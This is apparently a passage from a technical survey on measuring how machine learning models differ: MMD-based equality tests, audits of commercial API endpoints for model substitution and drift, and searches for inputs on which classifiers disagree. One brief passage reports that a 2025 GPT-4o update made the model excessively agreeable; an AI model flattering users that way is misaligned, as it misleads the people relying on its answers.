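MMD = average k within the reference + average k within the endpoint − 2 · average k between them.

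Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the reference gives "yes" 80% of the time while the endpoint gives it 50% of the time. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the endpoint match with probability 0.50, as do one answer from each. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. It would be zero if both sources gave "yes" equally often, even if many of their individual answers differed.

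Counting matches position by position misses some differences. A model that writes "red apple" or "green pear" with equal probability has an MMD of zero from one that writes "red pear" or "green apple", because both models use each word equally often in each position. Gao and colleagues accept this because the test needs few samples. Comparing only whole answers would detect any difference with enough samples, but hardly any two long answers in a small sample are identical. Gao and colleagues also state that the MMD obeys the triangle inequality, but only its square root does. In the yes-or-no example, a third source with 65% "yes" would have an MMD of 0.045 from each of the other two. These add up to 0.09, half the MMD of 0.18 between those two sources.

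With ten samples per prompt, the test detected a median of 77% of quantised or watermarked models. Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to save money, and watermarking biases word choice so that software can recognise the text later. To compare models with different tokenizers, Gao and colleagues matched characters instead of tokens. This made small changes harder to detect, but the test still always distinguished between any two of 13 models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, which it distinguished about 75% of the time.

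With enough samples, even a trivial difference between two models becomes statistically significant, so the MMD itself measures their distance better than the test result does. Among the 13 models, those from the same family, such as Llama, clustered together, but models of similar size did not. These clusters don't establish that one model was trained from another, which requires different tests.

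### Comparing embedded answers

Matching characters counts a paraphrase as a difference. Embedding models reduce this problem by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The data kernel perspective space, used in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024), turns embeddings into distances between models. The method sends the same queries to every model, samples several answers to each query, and averages the embeddings of each model's answers to that query. This gives every model a table with one row per query, and we can subtract any two tables even if the models have different architectures. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then places the models as points in a space of few dimensions, preserving the distances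 between the tables as closely as possible.

For a single query, the squared distance between two average embeddings is also an MMD, with the inner product of two embeddings as the similarity k. This k makes the comparison less sensitive to wording, but averaging loses information. A model that produces strong arguments for a proposal half the time and strong arguments against it the other half could have nearly the same average embedding as a model that is always neutral.

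*Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) gives conditions under which the models' estimated positions approach their true ones. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) points out that sampling more answers quickly becomes expensive, so results that assume unlimited samples are unrealistic.

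A more basic problem is that embeddings may not capture the differences that matter. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Answers to different prompts had a median cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their embeddings) of about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt had a similarity of around 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. Much of this similarity comes from sharing a language, topic, length and style. A similarity of 0.7 between two models' answers may therefore show only that both answered the question. The paper finds that cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers express the same idea.

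### Audits of commercial endpoints

Someone who pays for a named model can't see which model answers, so a provider could save money by serving a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this model substitution. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of the published weights at both full and half precision, and they flagged 11. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B endpoint had an MMD of 0.03 from the original model, about as large as the MMD between the original and GPT-3.5 Turbo. This doesn't mean that Perplexity served another model, since changed sampling settings can also have a large effect. The results describe the services as they were in 2024.

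In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a few specially written queries and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the model the reseller named. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Other mismatches were between close relatives, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and are weaker evidence of substitution. On test endpoints whose true models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, compared with 5% and 19% for Model Equality Testing.

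A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee the same behaviour. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet their endpoints answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Model Equality Testing's result also depended on the prompts: for the same three endpoints, it found no difference on competition mathematics but a significant difference on harmful requests.

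Monitoring one endpoint over time is cheaper if it returns some probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values vary between identical requests because other users' requests in the same batch and differences in hardware affect the calculation, so the test compares averages from different periods. In experiments on open models, it could detect a single step of additional training.

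Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. None of the providers they contacted confirmed what had changed. The method can't distinguish new weights from new software. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

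### When a change of settings looks like a change of model

The same weights can produce different text depending on how a company runs them. The company chooses a temperature, which controls how random the output is, and may exclude unlikely tokens or penalise repetition. It may also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's message.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with three different system prompts each, leaving the weights unchanged. Model Equality Testing detected a difference in 10 of the 15 cases. A system prompt of one space was enough to produce a detectable difference in three of the five models. Such changes are common in practice, as 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, deviated from the official message format.

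Whether these 10 results are errors depends on what the test is for. Wang and colleagues count them as false alarms because the model was the same. Chauvin and colleagues argue that users should know about any systematic change in the output, since it can affect their software or research. Someone reproducing an experiment should care about a hidden system prompt, but someone accusing a provider of fraud needs a test that ignores it.

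Wang and colleagues test whether two models differ by comparing which tool each chooses when several would do, such as one of three calendar programs. They use 20 such situations with 50 samples each and compute an MMD in which two choices count as similar only if they are identical. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and gave one false alarm in the 15 cases with system prompts. It found no difference for seven of nine OpenRouter endpoints, whereas Model Equality Testing found no difference for only one. Nobody outside the providers knows which models these endpoints ran, so the comparison can't show which test was right.

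Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address the harder case in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. They run the claimed model themselves and score how improbable each of the endpoint's answers is under that model, compared with its normal output. A different temperature or system prompt shifts the scores of all answers together, so they first choose the temperature that best fits the whole batch. They then count the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above normal. They set the threshold by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

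This kept false alarms at or below 7% on each of 26 endpoints considered honest. With 200 requests, the new test detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases when 10% of the answers came from a substitute. When calibrated to tolerate the same settings, neither Model Equality Testing nor another established test detected the main substitutes at all when they supplied 10% of the answers. But in one case, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, served by its developer. With long answers, the new test detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests.

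The test's results depend heavily on the range of permitted settings. Without settings that penalise repeated words, it would have flagged one developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises several earlier tests for comparing a service with only one reference configuration, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports that overriding settings can make its own test reject an unchanged model. The test in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 attempted substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. But the controls compared a reference service with itself, so they don't show how often the test would raise false alarms under another company's settings. Even for identical settings, no alarms in 16 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%.

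### How much ordinary variation to expect

A single provider's service also varies. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, between March and May 2026. They recorded the "system fingerprint", a label OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. The responses for each name carried between 37 and 223 different labels, and no label accounted for more than 19% of a name's responses. Even names with a fixed date, which users tend to treat as permanent versions, had dozens of labels.

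Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that this much variation can defeat tests that treat a model's output distribution as its identity. Their data don't quite establish that, because they counted labels and did not measure how much the text changed. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the labels mean, and two configurations may produce nearly the same output. The result does show that one sample from an endpoint is a poor reference. Comparing samples taken on several days gives a better idea of the endpoint's ordinary variation. A difference from another endpoint should clearly exceed that variation.

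Pooling these repeated samples averages out their variation, which makes it easier to tell two models apart but also hides gradual drift. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore separate substitution from drift, in which the provider changes the system but still regards it as the same model. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name did not change, so researchers who had tested it shortly before could not tell whether their results still applied.

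### Access and cost

When Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log-probabilities, and those returned them for at most the 20 most likely tokens. These are enough to monitor one endpoint but not to score an arbitrary text, which usually contains tokens outside the top 20. Providers can also remove access. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests.

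| Method | Source | What the user needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood vectors | Oyama and colleagues | Probabilities for chosen texts | About 10 minutes on one GPU for a 7B model |
| Log-probability tracking | Chauvin and colleagues | Log-probabilities for one output token | $0.14 a year for hourly sampling |
| Model Equality Testing | Gao and colleagues | Text from the endpoint and a reference | Under $1 per set of prompts |
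| Comparison of tool choices | Wang and colleagues | Tool choices from the endpoint and a reference | 1,000 queries, under $1 |
| Count of surprising answers | Mei and colleagues | Text from the endpoint and the claimed model's weights | 200 requests, under $0.16, plus 2–8 GPU minutes |

A single audit is cheap with any of these methods, but the costs of continuous monitoring add up. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly sampling for Model Equality Testing would cost $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, about a thousand times as much as their own method. Detecting rare substitutions is also expensive because it takes many requests. Mei and colleagues tested a case in which the previous release of a Qwen model, served by an outside provider, gave 10% of the short answers. They detected the substitution 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% of the time with 400. When the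 older release gave 5% of the answers, they detected it only 17% of the time with 400 requests.

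## Searching for inputs on which models disagree

Random sampling works badly for models that rarely disagree. If two models give different hard predictions on a share d of all inputs, n random inputs contain no conflict with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one conflict, n must be at least

ln(0.05)/ln(1 − d).

This means 2,995 inputs when d is 0.1% and about three million when d is one in a million. Even three million inputs would contain only three conflicts on average.

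A search needs fewer inputs because it uses the models' outputs so far to choose the next input. Suppose two models label numbers between 0 and 1 as "low" or "high". The first switches to "high" at 0.700 and the second at 0.701, so they disagree on 0.1% of the range. A search can find a disagreement by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the first model's switching point. Both models label 0.5 as low and 0.75 as high, so the next number to try is 0.625, halfway between them. The tenth number tried, about 0.7002, is high for the first model and low for the second. An image has thousands of pixels instead of one number, so there is no single interval to halve, but the models' scores can still guide a search towards images on which they disagree.

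### Differential testing

Long before neural networks became common, software engineers used differential testing, in which they run several systems built for the same task on the same inputs and treat conflicting outputs as a sign of a fault. If two compilers translate the same valid program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler probably has a bug, and the tester doesn't need to know the correct result in advance. William McKeeman described the technique in 1998 in *Differential Testing for Software*. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) lists later uses on PDF viewers, mobile apps and space flight software.

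The technique suits machine learning because it avoids labelling test inputs by hand, which is expensive. But *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) points out that a conflict does not show which system is faulty, and that the quality of the test depends on its inputs. Search tools address the second problem by generating inputs that are likely to cause conflicts.

### DeepXplore: following the gradient

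According to Ahuja and colleagues, DeepXplore was the first tool to apply differential testing to neural networks. It needs white-box access because it uses gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect a model's outputs. The search works as follows:

1. Take a seed input that all the models assign to the same class c, and pick one model j at random.
2. For the current input x, calculate the objective Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x), where the sum covers all models except j. F_k(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron (hidden unit) that no test input has activated yet.
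3. Calculate the gradient of the objective, and adjust it so that the input stays realistic.
4. Change x by a small step in the direction of the adjusted gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until model j gives a different answer from the others, then save the input.

The sum keeps the other models at the original answer, while the term with λ₁ pushes model j away from it. Suppose three models distinguish cars from faces, and the third is model j. They give a photograph probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for "car". With λ₁ = 1 and without the neuron term, the objective is 0.95. If the search changes the probabilities to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.30, the objective rises to 1.40, and the third model now answers "face".

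The adjustment in step 3 depends on the kind of input. For images, one option brightened or darkened all pixels by the same amount, as a change in lighting would. Other options covered part of the image with a rectangle or with small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. To keep Android apps working, the search could only add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components.

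Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets: handwritten digits, everyday photographs, road images, PDF files and Android apps. From 2,000 seeds per run, they found between 789 and 2,000 conflicts for each network. The tool produced about one conflict per second on average on a laptop. In one case, slightly darkening a road image changed a network's steering decision from left to right, which would have sent the car into a guardrail.

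The neuron term is the most doubtful part of the method. Pei and colleagues added it because a search for conflicts alone might keep finding variants of the same conflict. They measured progress by neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. In three experiments on handwritten digits, the term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of conflicts by 10–14%. It also increased diversity by 7–30%, but they defined diversity as the average pixel difference between the generated images and their seeds. This measures how much each image changed, not how much the images differ from one another.

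High coverage doesn't show that testing is complete either. The ordinary PDF test set already activated every neuron in the three PDF networks, yet DeepXplore found 789 to 1,253 conflicts for each of them. Ahuja and colleagues report, however, that later studies confirmed a link between higher coverage and a better chance of finding wrong classifications. Coverage may therefore help in choosing test inputs, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly two models have been compared.

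### DiffChaser: searching near the decision boundary

DeepXplore has trouble with models that are almost identical, such as a network and its quantised version for mobile phones. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) is designed for this case. The two versions have nearly the same decision boundaries, so they disagree mainly on inputs in the thin gaps between the boundaries. Such an input is close to both boundaries, so each model gives its top two classes almost the same score. *DiffChaser* therefore searches for inputs that minimise the difference between the top two scores.

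DiffChaser searches for inputs on which two models disagree using a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly combines and alters them. It starts with 1,000 copies of a seed image, each with a little random noise. It favours the images with the smallest gap between the top two scores, exchanges pixels between them, and sets some pixels to random values. It stops when the two models give an image different labels.

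Xie and colleagues call the method black-box because it needs neither weights nor gradients. It does need the scores of at least one of the two models, so predicted labels alone are not enough. If the phone version returns only labels, the search can use the original model's scores.

They tested the method on LeNet-1 and LeNet-5, two small networks that classify handwritten digits, and on ResNet-20, which classifies small colour photographs. They made close copies of each network by storing some or all of the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. Each tool had two minutes per seed, and the table shows the percentage of 100 seeds from which it reached a conflict. TensorFuzz is another black-box tool.

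| Network | Share of weights reduced | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 1% | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ResNet-20 | 1% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |

A failed search is weak evidence that two models are similar. DeepXplore found a conflict between LeNet-1 and its fully reduced copy from only one seed in a hundred, while DiffChaser found one from every seed. DiffChaser's 100% is the share of seeds from which its search could reach a conflict, so it doesn't show how often the models disagree on ordinary images.

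The method also detected unintended changes. When Xie and colleagues converted the three networks to Apple's CoreML format without quantising them, the search found conflicts from 85–100% of the seeds. When they converted the networks to Google's TensorFlow Lite, it found conflicts from 4–18%. Xie and colleagues suggest that differences in software or in how the platforms handle decimal numbers may have caused the conflicts.

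### SINVAD and DiffGAN: searching among plausible images

DeepXplore and DiffChaser both edit the pixels of existing images. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, object that a failure on an oddly altered image may not matter, because such an image is unlikely to occur in practice. Most possible combinations of pixels look like television static, and an unrestricted search easily ends up among them. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) notes the same problem in images from near the networks' boundaries, which often contain a lot of noise.

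SINVAD instead searches the compressed space of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to turn images into shorter lists of numbers and back again. The search changes the list, and the second network turns each new list into an image. When Kang and colleagues ran a search with the same goal in both spaces, searching over pixels produced noise, while searching over lists produced something like a digit. They also found images of house numbers that a nine-layer network and the larger VGG-19 classified differently. They suggest that if many of these images had grey backgrounds, for example, that could reveal a weakness of one network, but they show only a few images and call the results far from conclusive.

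Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, took this approach further with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. DiffGAN searches for lists that make the generator produce conflicts. It uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals, which favours candidates that no other candidate beats on every goal. DiffGAN has two goals:

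- Divergence is the Euclidean distance between the two models' probabilities, plus 1 if their labels differ. Two models that choose the same class are always less than 1 apart, so every conflict outranks every agreement.
- Diversity is the image's distance from the most similar group of conflicts found so far.

For example, two models might give one image probabilities of (95%, 5%) and (55%, 45%), which are 0.57 apart, and another image (60%, 40%) and (40%, 60%), which are 0.28 apart. Only the second image causes a conflict, so it gets the extra 1 and scores 1.28.

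In a one-hour test on one pair of models, adding the diversity goal to a search for divergence reduced the number of conflicts found from 109,146 to 80,700, but raised the diversity score of the images from 739 to 2,397. A large set of conflicts can therefore consist mostly of near-duplicates.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DiffGAN with DRfuzz, which alters existing images according to fixed rules. They used eight pairs of classifiers for digits or small colour photographs, and the accuracies within each pair differed by at most 3.68 percentage points. In the same running time, DiffGAN found about four times as many conflicts on average. For one pair of digit classifiers, DiffGAN found around 5,000 conflicts in an hour and DRfuzz found around 1,230. The ordinary test set of 10,000 images contained only 82 for that pair.

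Using a generator makes unrealistic images less common but doesn't eliminate them. DiffGAN discards images that its discriminator rejects or that look too different from every real image. Three people then judged samples of the rest, and a majority considered 80–91% of the digits and 71–78% of the photographs valid. For DRfuzz, the figures were 75–82% and 58–67%. The search can also miss real disagreements, because it only covers images that the generator can produce.

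### Searches that separate newer models

The networks in these experiments are tiny by today's standards, but similar searches work on larger ones. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four image classifiers that developers had trained to resist adversarial inputs, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a model. Two were convolutional networks and two were transformers. For each pair of models, they chose two classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched a generator's input space for an image that minimised

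−log f_A(lion) − log f_B(race car),

where f_A and f_B are the two models' probabilities. This sum is close to zero only if the first model is nearly certain of "lion" and the second is nearly certain of "race car". The search needs the probabilities but no gradients. Eight attempts per combination of models and classes supplied 991 of the 1,008 images that the experiment required, and further attempts supplied the rest.

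Such inputs can also separate models that look alike on ordinary data. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compares six models by their ratings of how different two faces are. Layers of different models gave similar ratings for random faces, but when the faces were chosen to maximise disagreement, each layer's ratings differed clearly from those of every layer in the other models.

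A language model can write prompts on which other models are likely to disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew random pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 and had three models write requests in which the two values conflicted. One request was for a short text telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% of IT costs, without any caveats. Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of them. These proportions do not apply to everyday use, because the requests were designed to be difficult.

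*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) searches near the boundary between two tokens, much as DiffChaser searches near the boundary between two classes. It looks for "border inputs", on which two possible first tokens tie for the highest score. At a temperature near zero, a model almost always produces the token with the highest score, so a tiny change to the model can break the tie and change the output. If two tokens both score 5.00, each appears half the time. If an update raises one score to 5.01, that token appears only 50.25% of the time at a temperature of 1, but more than 99.99% of the time at a temperature of 0.001.

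This search works without scores. The user sends random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps the border inputs, which are those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial services that Chauvin and colleagues tested, finding enough border inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests. To check for a change later, the user sends the same inputs again and compares the answers. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 131 endpoints and report that it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text. However, because very small changes to a model can alter its answers to border inputs, a different answer doesn't show that the model has changed much.

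### What a conflict proves

If two models each give a stable answer to an input and the answers differ, the models don't compute the same function, but this doesn't show how often they disagree. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if neither model has a tie for its top class, the models will also disagree on images very close to that input. The region where they disagree therefore has some size, but it may not contain any image that anyone would take.

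The number of conflicts found doesn't measure the disagreement rate either. On the ordinary test set, one of DiffGAN's pairs of photograph classifiers disagreed on 9.6% of the images and another on 19.9%. In three hours, the search found about 214,000 conflicts for the first pair and 199,000 for the second, so ranking the pairs by the number of conflicts would have reversed their order.

Estimating how often a difference matters requires inputs that the search did not select. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads paired answers to one set of prompts and proposes a difference, which a statistical test then checks on different prompts. For classifiers, one can try to extend a single input on which they disagree to a whole region of disagreement, then estimate how many ordinary inputs fall within it.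 *PromptSplit* (2026) looks directly for groups of prompts on which models differ. In a test on 30,000 image captions, it found clusters for which image generators produced systematically different pictures.

A disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. Pei and colleagues treated the models' majority answer as correct, which is impossible with two models and unreliable if several models share an error. Reznik and colleagues instead had ten people judge each image by choosing between the two classes the models had given it. A participant's choice matched the majority answer of the others about 85–87% of the time, but each of the four models matched only 49–51% of the participants' choices on the images designed to make it disagree with another model.

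The two models always chose opposite classes, so every human answer matched exactly one of them, and the models' average agreement with people had to be 50%. The informative result is that no model agreed with people clearly more often than the others, even on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

The same experiment shows that a search makes its targets look worse than other models. On images designed to make two other models disagree, each of the four models matched 65–72% of human choices. A ranking is therefore fair only if every model is a target equally often, or none is.

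Models can give different answers that are all unacceptable. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's published rules, using three language models as judges. By majority vote, the judges found a violation or an unclear case in all five answers for 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, compared with 5.1% of the requests on which the five models disagreed strongly. The judges agreed only moderately with one another, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

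Searching for disagreements cannot reveal errors that all the models share. Pei and colleagues considered this a minor problem because developers usually build and train their networks independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues found shared errors among language models, which suggests that this assumption is too optimistic. An outside check may therefore be as necessary when two models agree as when they disagree.

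Searching for one model's errors is a poor way to find inputs on which models disagree. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial images revealed a difference between models. Adversarial inputs tend to affect related models in the same way, which also makes them useful as fingerprints for identifying copied models.

If the form of a difference is already known, a search can help trace its cause. Pei and colleagues trained two copies of LeNet-5, one of them on data with 30% of the nines mislabelled as 1. They then generated images that the normal network classified as 9 and the mistrained network classified as 1, and looked for the training images most similar to these. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. However, someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not know which two digits to search for, as Pei and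 colleagues did.

### Search effort as a distance

If conflicts between similar models are harder to find, the effort of finding one might serve as a rough distance. Pei and colleagues tested this with variants of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. They changed the number of training images, the number of filters per layer or the number of epochs (passes through the training data). They then counted the steps that DeepXplore needed to find a first conflict with the original, averaged over 100 seeds:

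| What they changed | Size of the change | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1 | None found in 1,000 steps |
| Training images | 100 | 616 |
| Training images | 1,000 | 504 |
| Training images | 10,000 | 257 |
| Filters per layer | 1 | 70 |
| Filters per layer | 2 | 54 |
| Filters per layer | 4 | 19 |
| Training epochs | 5 | 454 |
| Training epochs | 10 | 434 |
| Training epochs | 40 | 210 |

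For each kind of change, a larger change made conflicts easier to find. Comparisons between different kinds of change are less reliable. A difference of one filter per layer seems to matter more than a difference of 10,000 training images, but the networks with different training images probably started from the same random weights, since changing one image produced no conflict. A network with a different number of filters cannot start from an identical list of weights, so its lower step count may partly reflect different starting weights rather than the architecture.

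The effort needed to find a disagreement also depends on how the search is done. DeepXplore took between 1.06 and 9.3 seconds to find a first disagreement among the same three photograph classifiers, depending only on its step size. The choice of tool made an even larger difference in the comparison with DiffChaser.

Even with a fixed method, effort measures how hard it is to reach a conflict from the seeds, not how often the models disagree. In the example with numbers between 0 and 1, the halving search would also succeed on its tenth attempt if the second model switched at 0.7003 or at 0.7011. The effort would be the same, although the models would disagree on 0.03% of inputs in the first case and 0.11% in the second.

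The success rate of a search can reveal changes in a model that barely affect its error rate on an ordinary test set. Kang and colleagues trained a series of digit classifiers, each with more of the labels for 0 and 1 mixed up. For each network, they measured how often a search starting from an image of one of these digits found an image that the network classified as the other. This success rate rose steadily as they mixed up more labels, but the error rate on the standard test set increased noticeably only after they had mixed up many.

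Using effort as a distance therefore requires the same tool, settings, seeds and time limit for every pair. Results from pairs of independent models can then show how much effort to expect when neither model was copied from the other. The distance should also account for failed searches. If a search finds conflicts quickly from five seeds and fails from the other 95, averaging only the successful searches would make two very similar models look far apart.

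## Mapping the regions where two models disagree

Someone choosing between two models needs to know which kinds of input the choice affects, and individual conflicting predictions do not show this. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, therefore study the whole disagreement region, including inputs that appear in no dataset. This region may have several separate parts and can be large even if the classifiers are about equally accurate. In their tests, the best classifiers for each task differed by less than 5% in performance but disagreed on 10.64–28.81% of the validation examples, depending on the dataset.

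One can estimate the size of a region where two models disagree, describe it with rules, predict whether a new input is likely to cause disagreement, or prove that the models never disagree in a given part of the input space.

### Volume, probability and importance

The size of a region can mean its share of all possible inputs (its volume) or its share of the inputs that occur in practice (its probability). Suppose two models approve or refuse loans based on yearly income, from $0 to $200,000, and existing debt, from $0 to $100,000. They disagree on 100 of 1,000 past applications, and 80 of those 100 come from applicants with an income of $20,000–30,000 and a debt of $10,000–20,000. This rectangle covers 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the possible combinations but contains 125 of the 1,000 applicants, or 12.5%. Putting income on a logarithmic scale would change the rectangle's share of the volume without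 changing either model.

Neither number measures how much the conflicts matter. If each conflict inside the rectangle involves a $500 loan and each of the other 20 involves a $200,000 mortgage, the rectangle contains 80% of the conflicts but only 1% of the disputed money.

For images, volume and probability differ far more. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), prove that a network whose output changes gradually gives nearly the same output for almost all images made of random pixels. Let an image have n pixel values between 0 and 1, and let the output change by at most L/√n times the distance between two images. For a random image, the output is then within t of its median with a probability of at least

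1 − L/(πt√n) · e^(−2πnt²/L²).

For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels (n = 3,072), with L = 10 and t = 0.1, the formula gives about 92%. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, it gives almost 100%. Real networks can be much steeper. With L = 100, the formula gives a negative number for the smaller image, so it guarantees nothing. The experiments still show the same effect. DenseNet, a convolutional network, classified the random images as birds, while a vision transformer classified them as frogs or cars. By volume, these two models disagree on almost every possible image, but this does not show how often they disagree on photographs.

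### Comparing decision regions between real images

To stay closer to real images, Somepalli and colleagues compare classifiers on planes that pass through three photographs:

1. Draw three training images at random.
2. Take the plane through them. Each point on it is a weighted sum of the three images, such as 50% airplane, 30% frog and 20% bird.
3. Have both models classify 2,500 points on the plane, covering the area around the three images.
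4. Calculate the share of points that both models assign to the same class, and average it over 500 planes.

The result, which the paper calls a reproducibility score, is one minus the disagreement from earlier sections, with 1.25 million blended images as the probe inputs. The paper compares the score to "intersection over union", a standard measure of overlap, but the score is simpler.

The researchers trained networks of most architectures from different random starting weights to see how much the score varies when the design stays the same. Two ResNet-18 convolutional networks agreed on 83.7% of the points. Two vision transformers agreed on 75.1%, and two MLP-Mixers, which process image patches with simple fully connected layers, agreed on 66.5%. Training the transformers with a different algorithm lowered their score to 69.6%. A score of 70% between two different architectures could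 therefore be unusually low or ordinary, depending on the architectures.

The convolutional networks all had similar decision regions. The transformer, the MLP-Mixer and a plain fully connected network differed substantially from them and from one another. For example, on one plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the transformer and the MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked.

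Somepalli and colleagues report that ResNet-18 was right on 95.3% of the test images and the transformer on 75.5%, so the two must disagree on at least 19.8% of them. These figures don't support their conclusion that the two networks make similar predictions on test data. The researchers also conclude that the networks draw very different boundaries. The score doesn't correct for accuracy, so some of the difference between the networks' regions may come from how well each one learned the task, not from its architecture.

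The score also doesn't show whether a disagreement is one large patch or hundreds of slivers. Somepalli and colleagues therefore count the connected class regions on each plane. They trained versions of ResNet-18 with different numbers of filters on data with 20% wrong labels. The regions broke into many fragments in networks just large enough to fit most of the training data. Retrained copies of these networks also agreed with each other less than copies of much smaller or larger ones did.

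### Counting the texts that each language model finds likely

Blending three texts as one blends images makes no sense, so a language model's input space needs a different treatment. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, restrict the space to texts of a fixed length that a model finds likely, meaning that its loss per token falls within a chosen range, such as 2 to 4. They exclude even lower losses because those texts mostly repeat the same words. The set is still far too large to list, so they estimate its properties from a sample:

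1. Start with random tokens and keep changing them, favouring changes that lower model A's loss, to collect texts in the chosen range.
2. Reweight the sample, which contains too many texts with a low loss, so that every text in the range counts equally.
3. Have model B score A's texts.
4. Repeat the procedure with the models' roles reversed.

The prediction disagreement PD(A→B) is the number of A's texts on which B has a higher loss than A. The prediction agreement PA(A→B) is the number on which B has a lower loss. One can also ignore differences below a threshold.

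The two samples need a common scale, because their sizes only reflect how long the sampler ran. Liu and colleagues use the texts that both models score within the range. If this applies to 80 of 100 texts sampled from A and 200 of 300 sampled from B, then A's full set is 100/80 = 1.25 times as large as the overlap and B's is 300/200 = 1.5 times as large. The table shows the four counts relative to PD(A→B):

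| Model A and model B | Tokens | PD(A→B) | PA(A→B) | PA(B→A) | PD(B→A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two toy models trained on digits | 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
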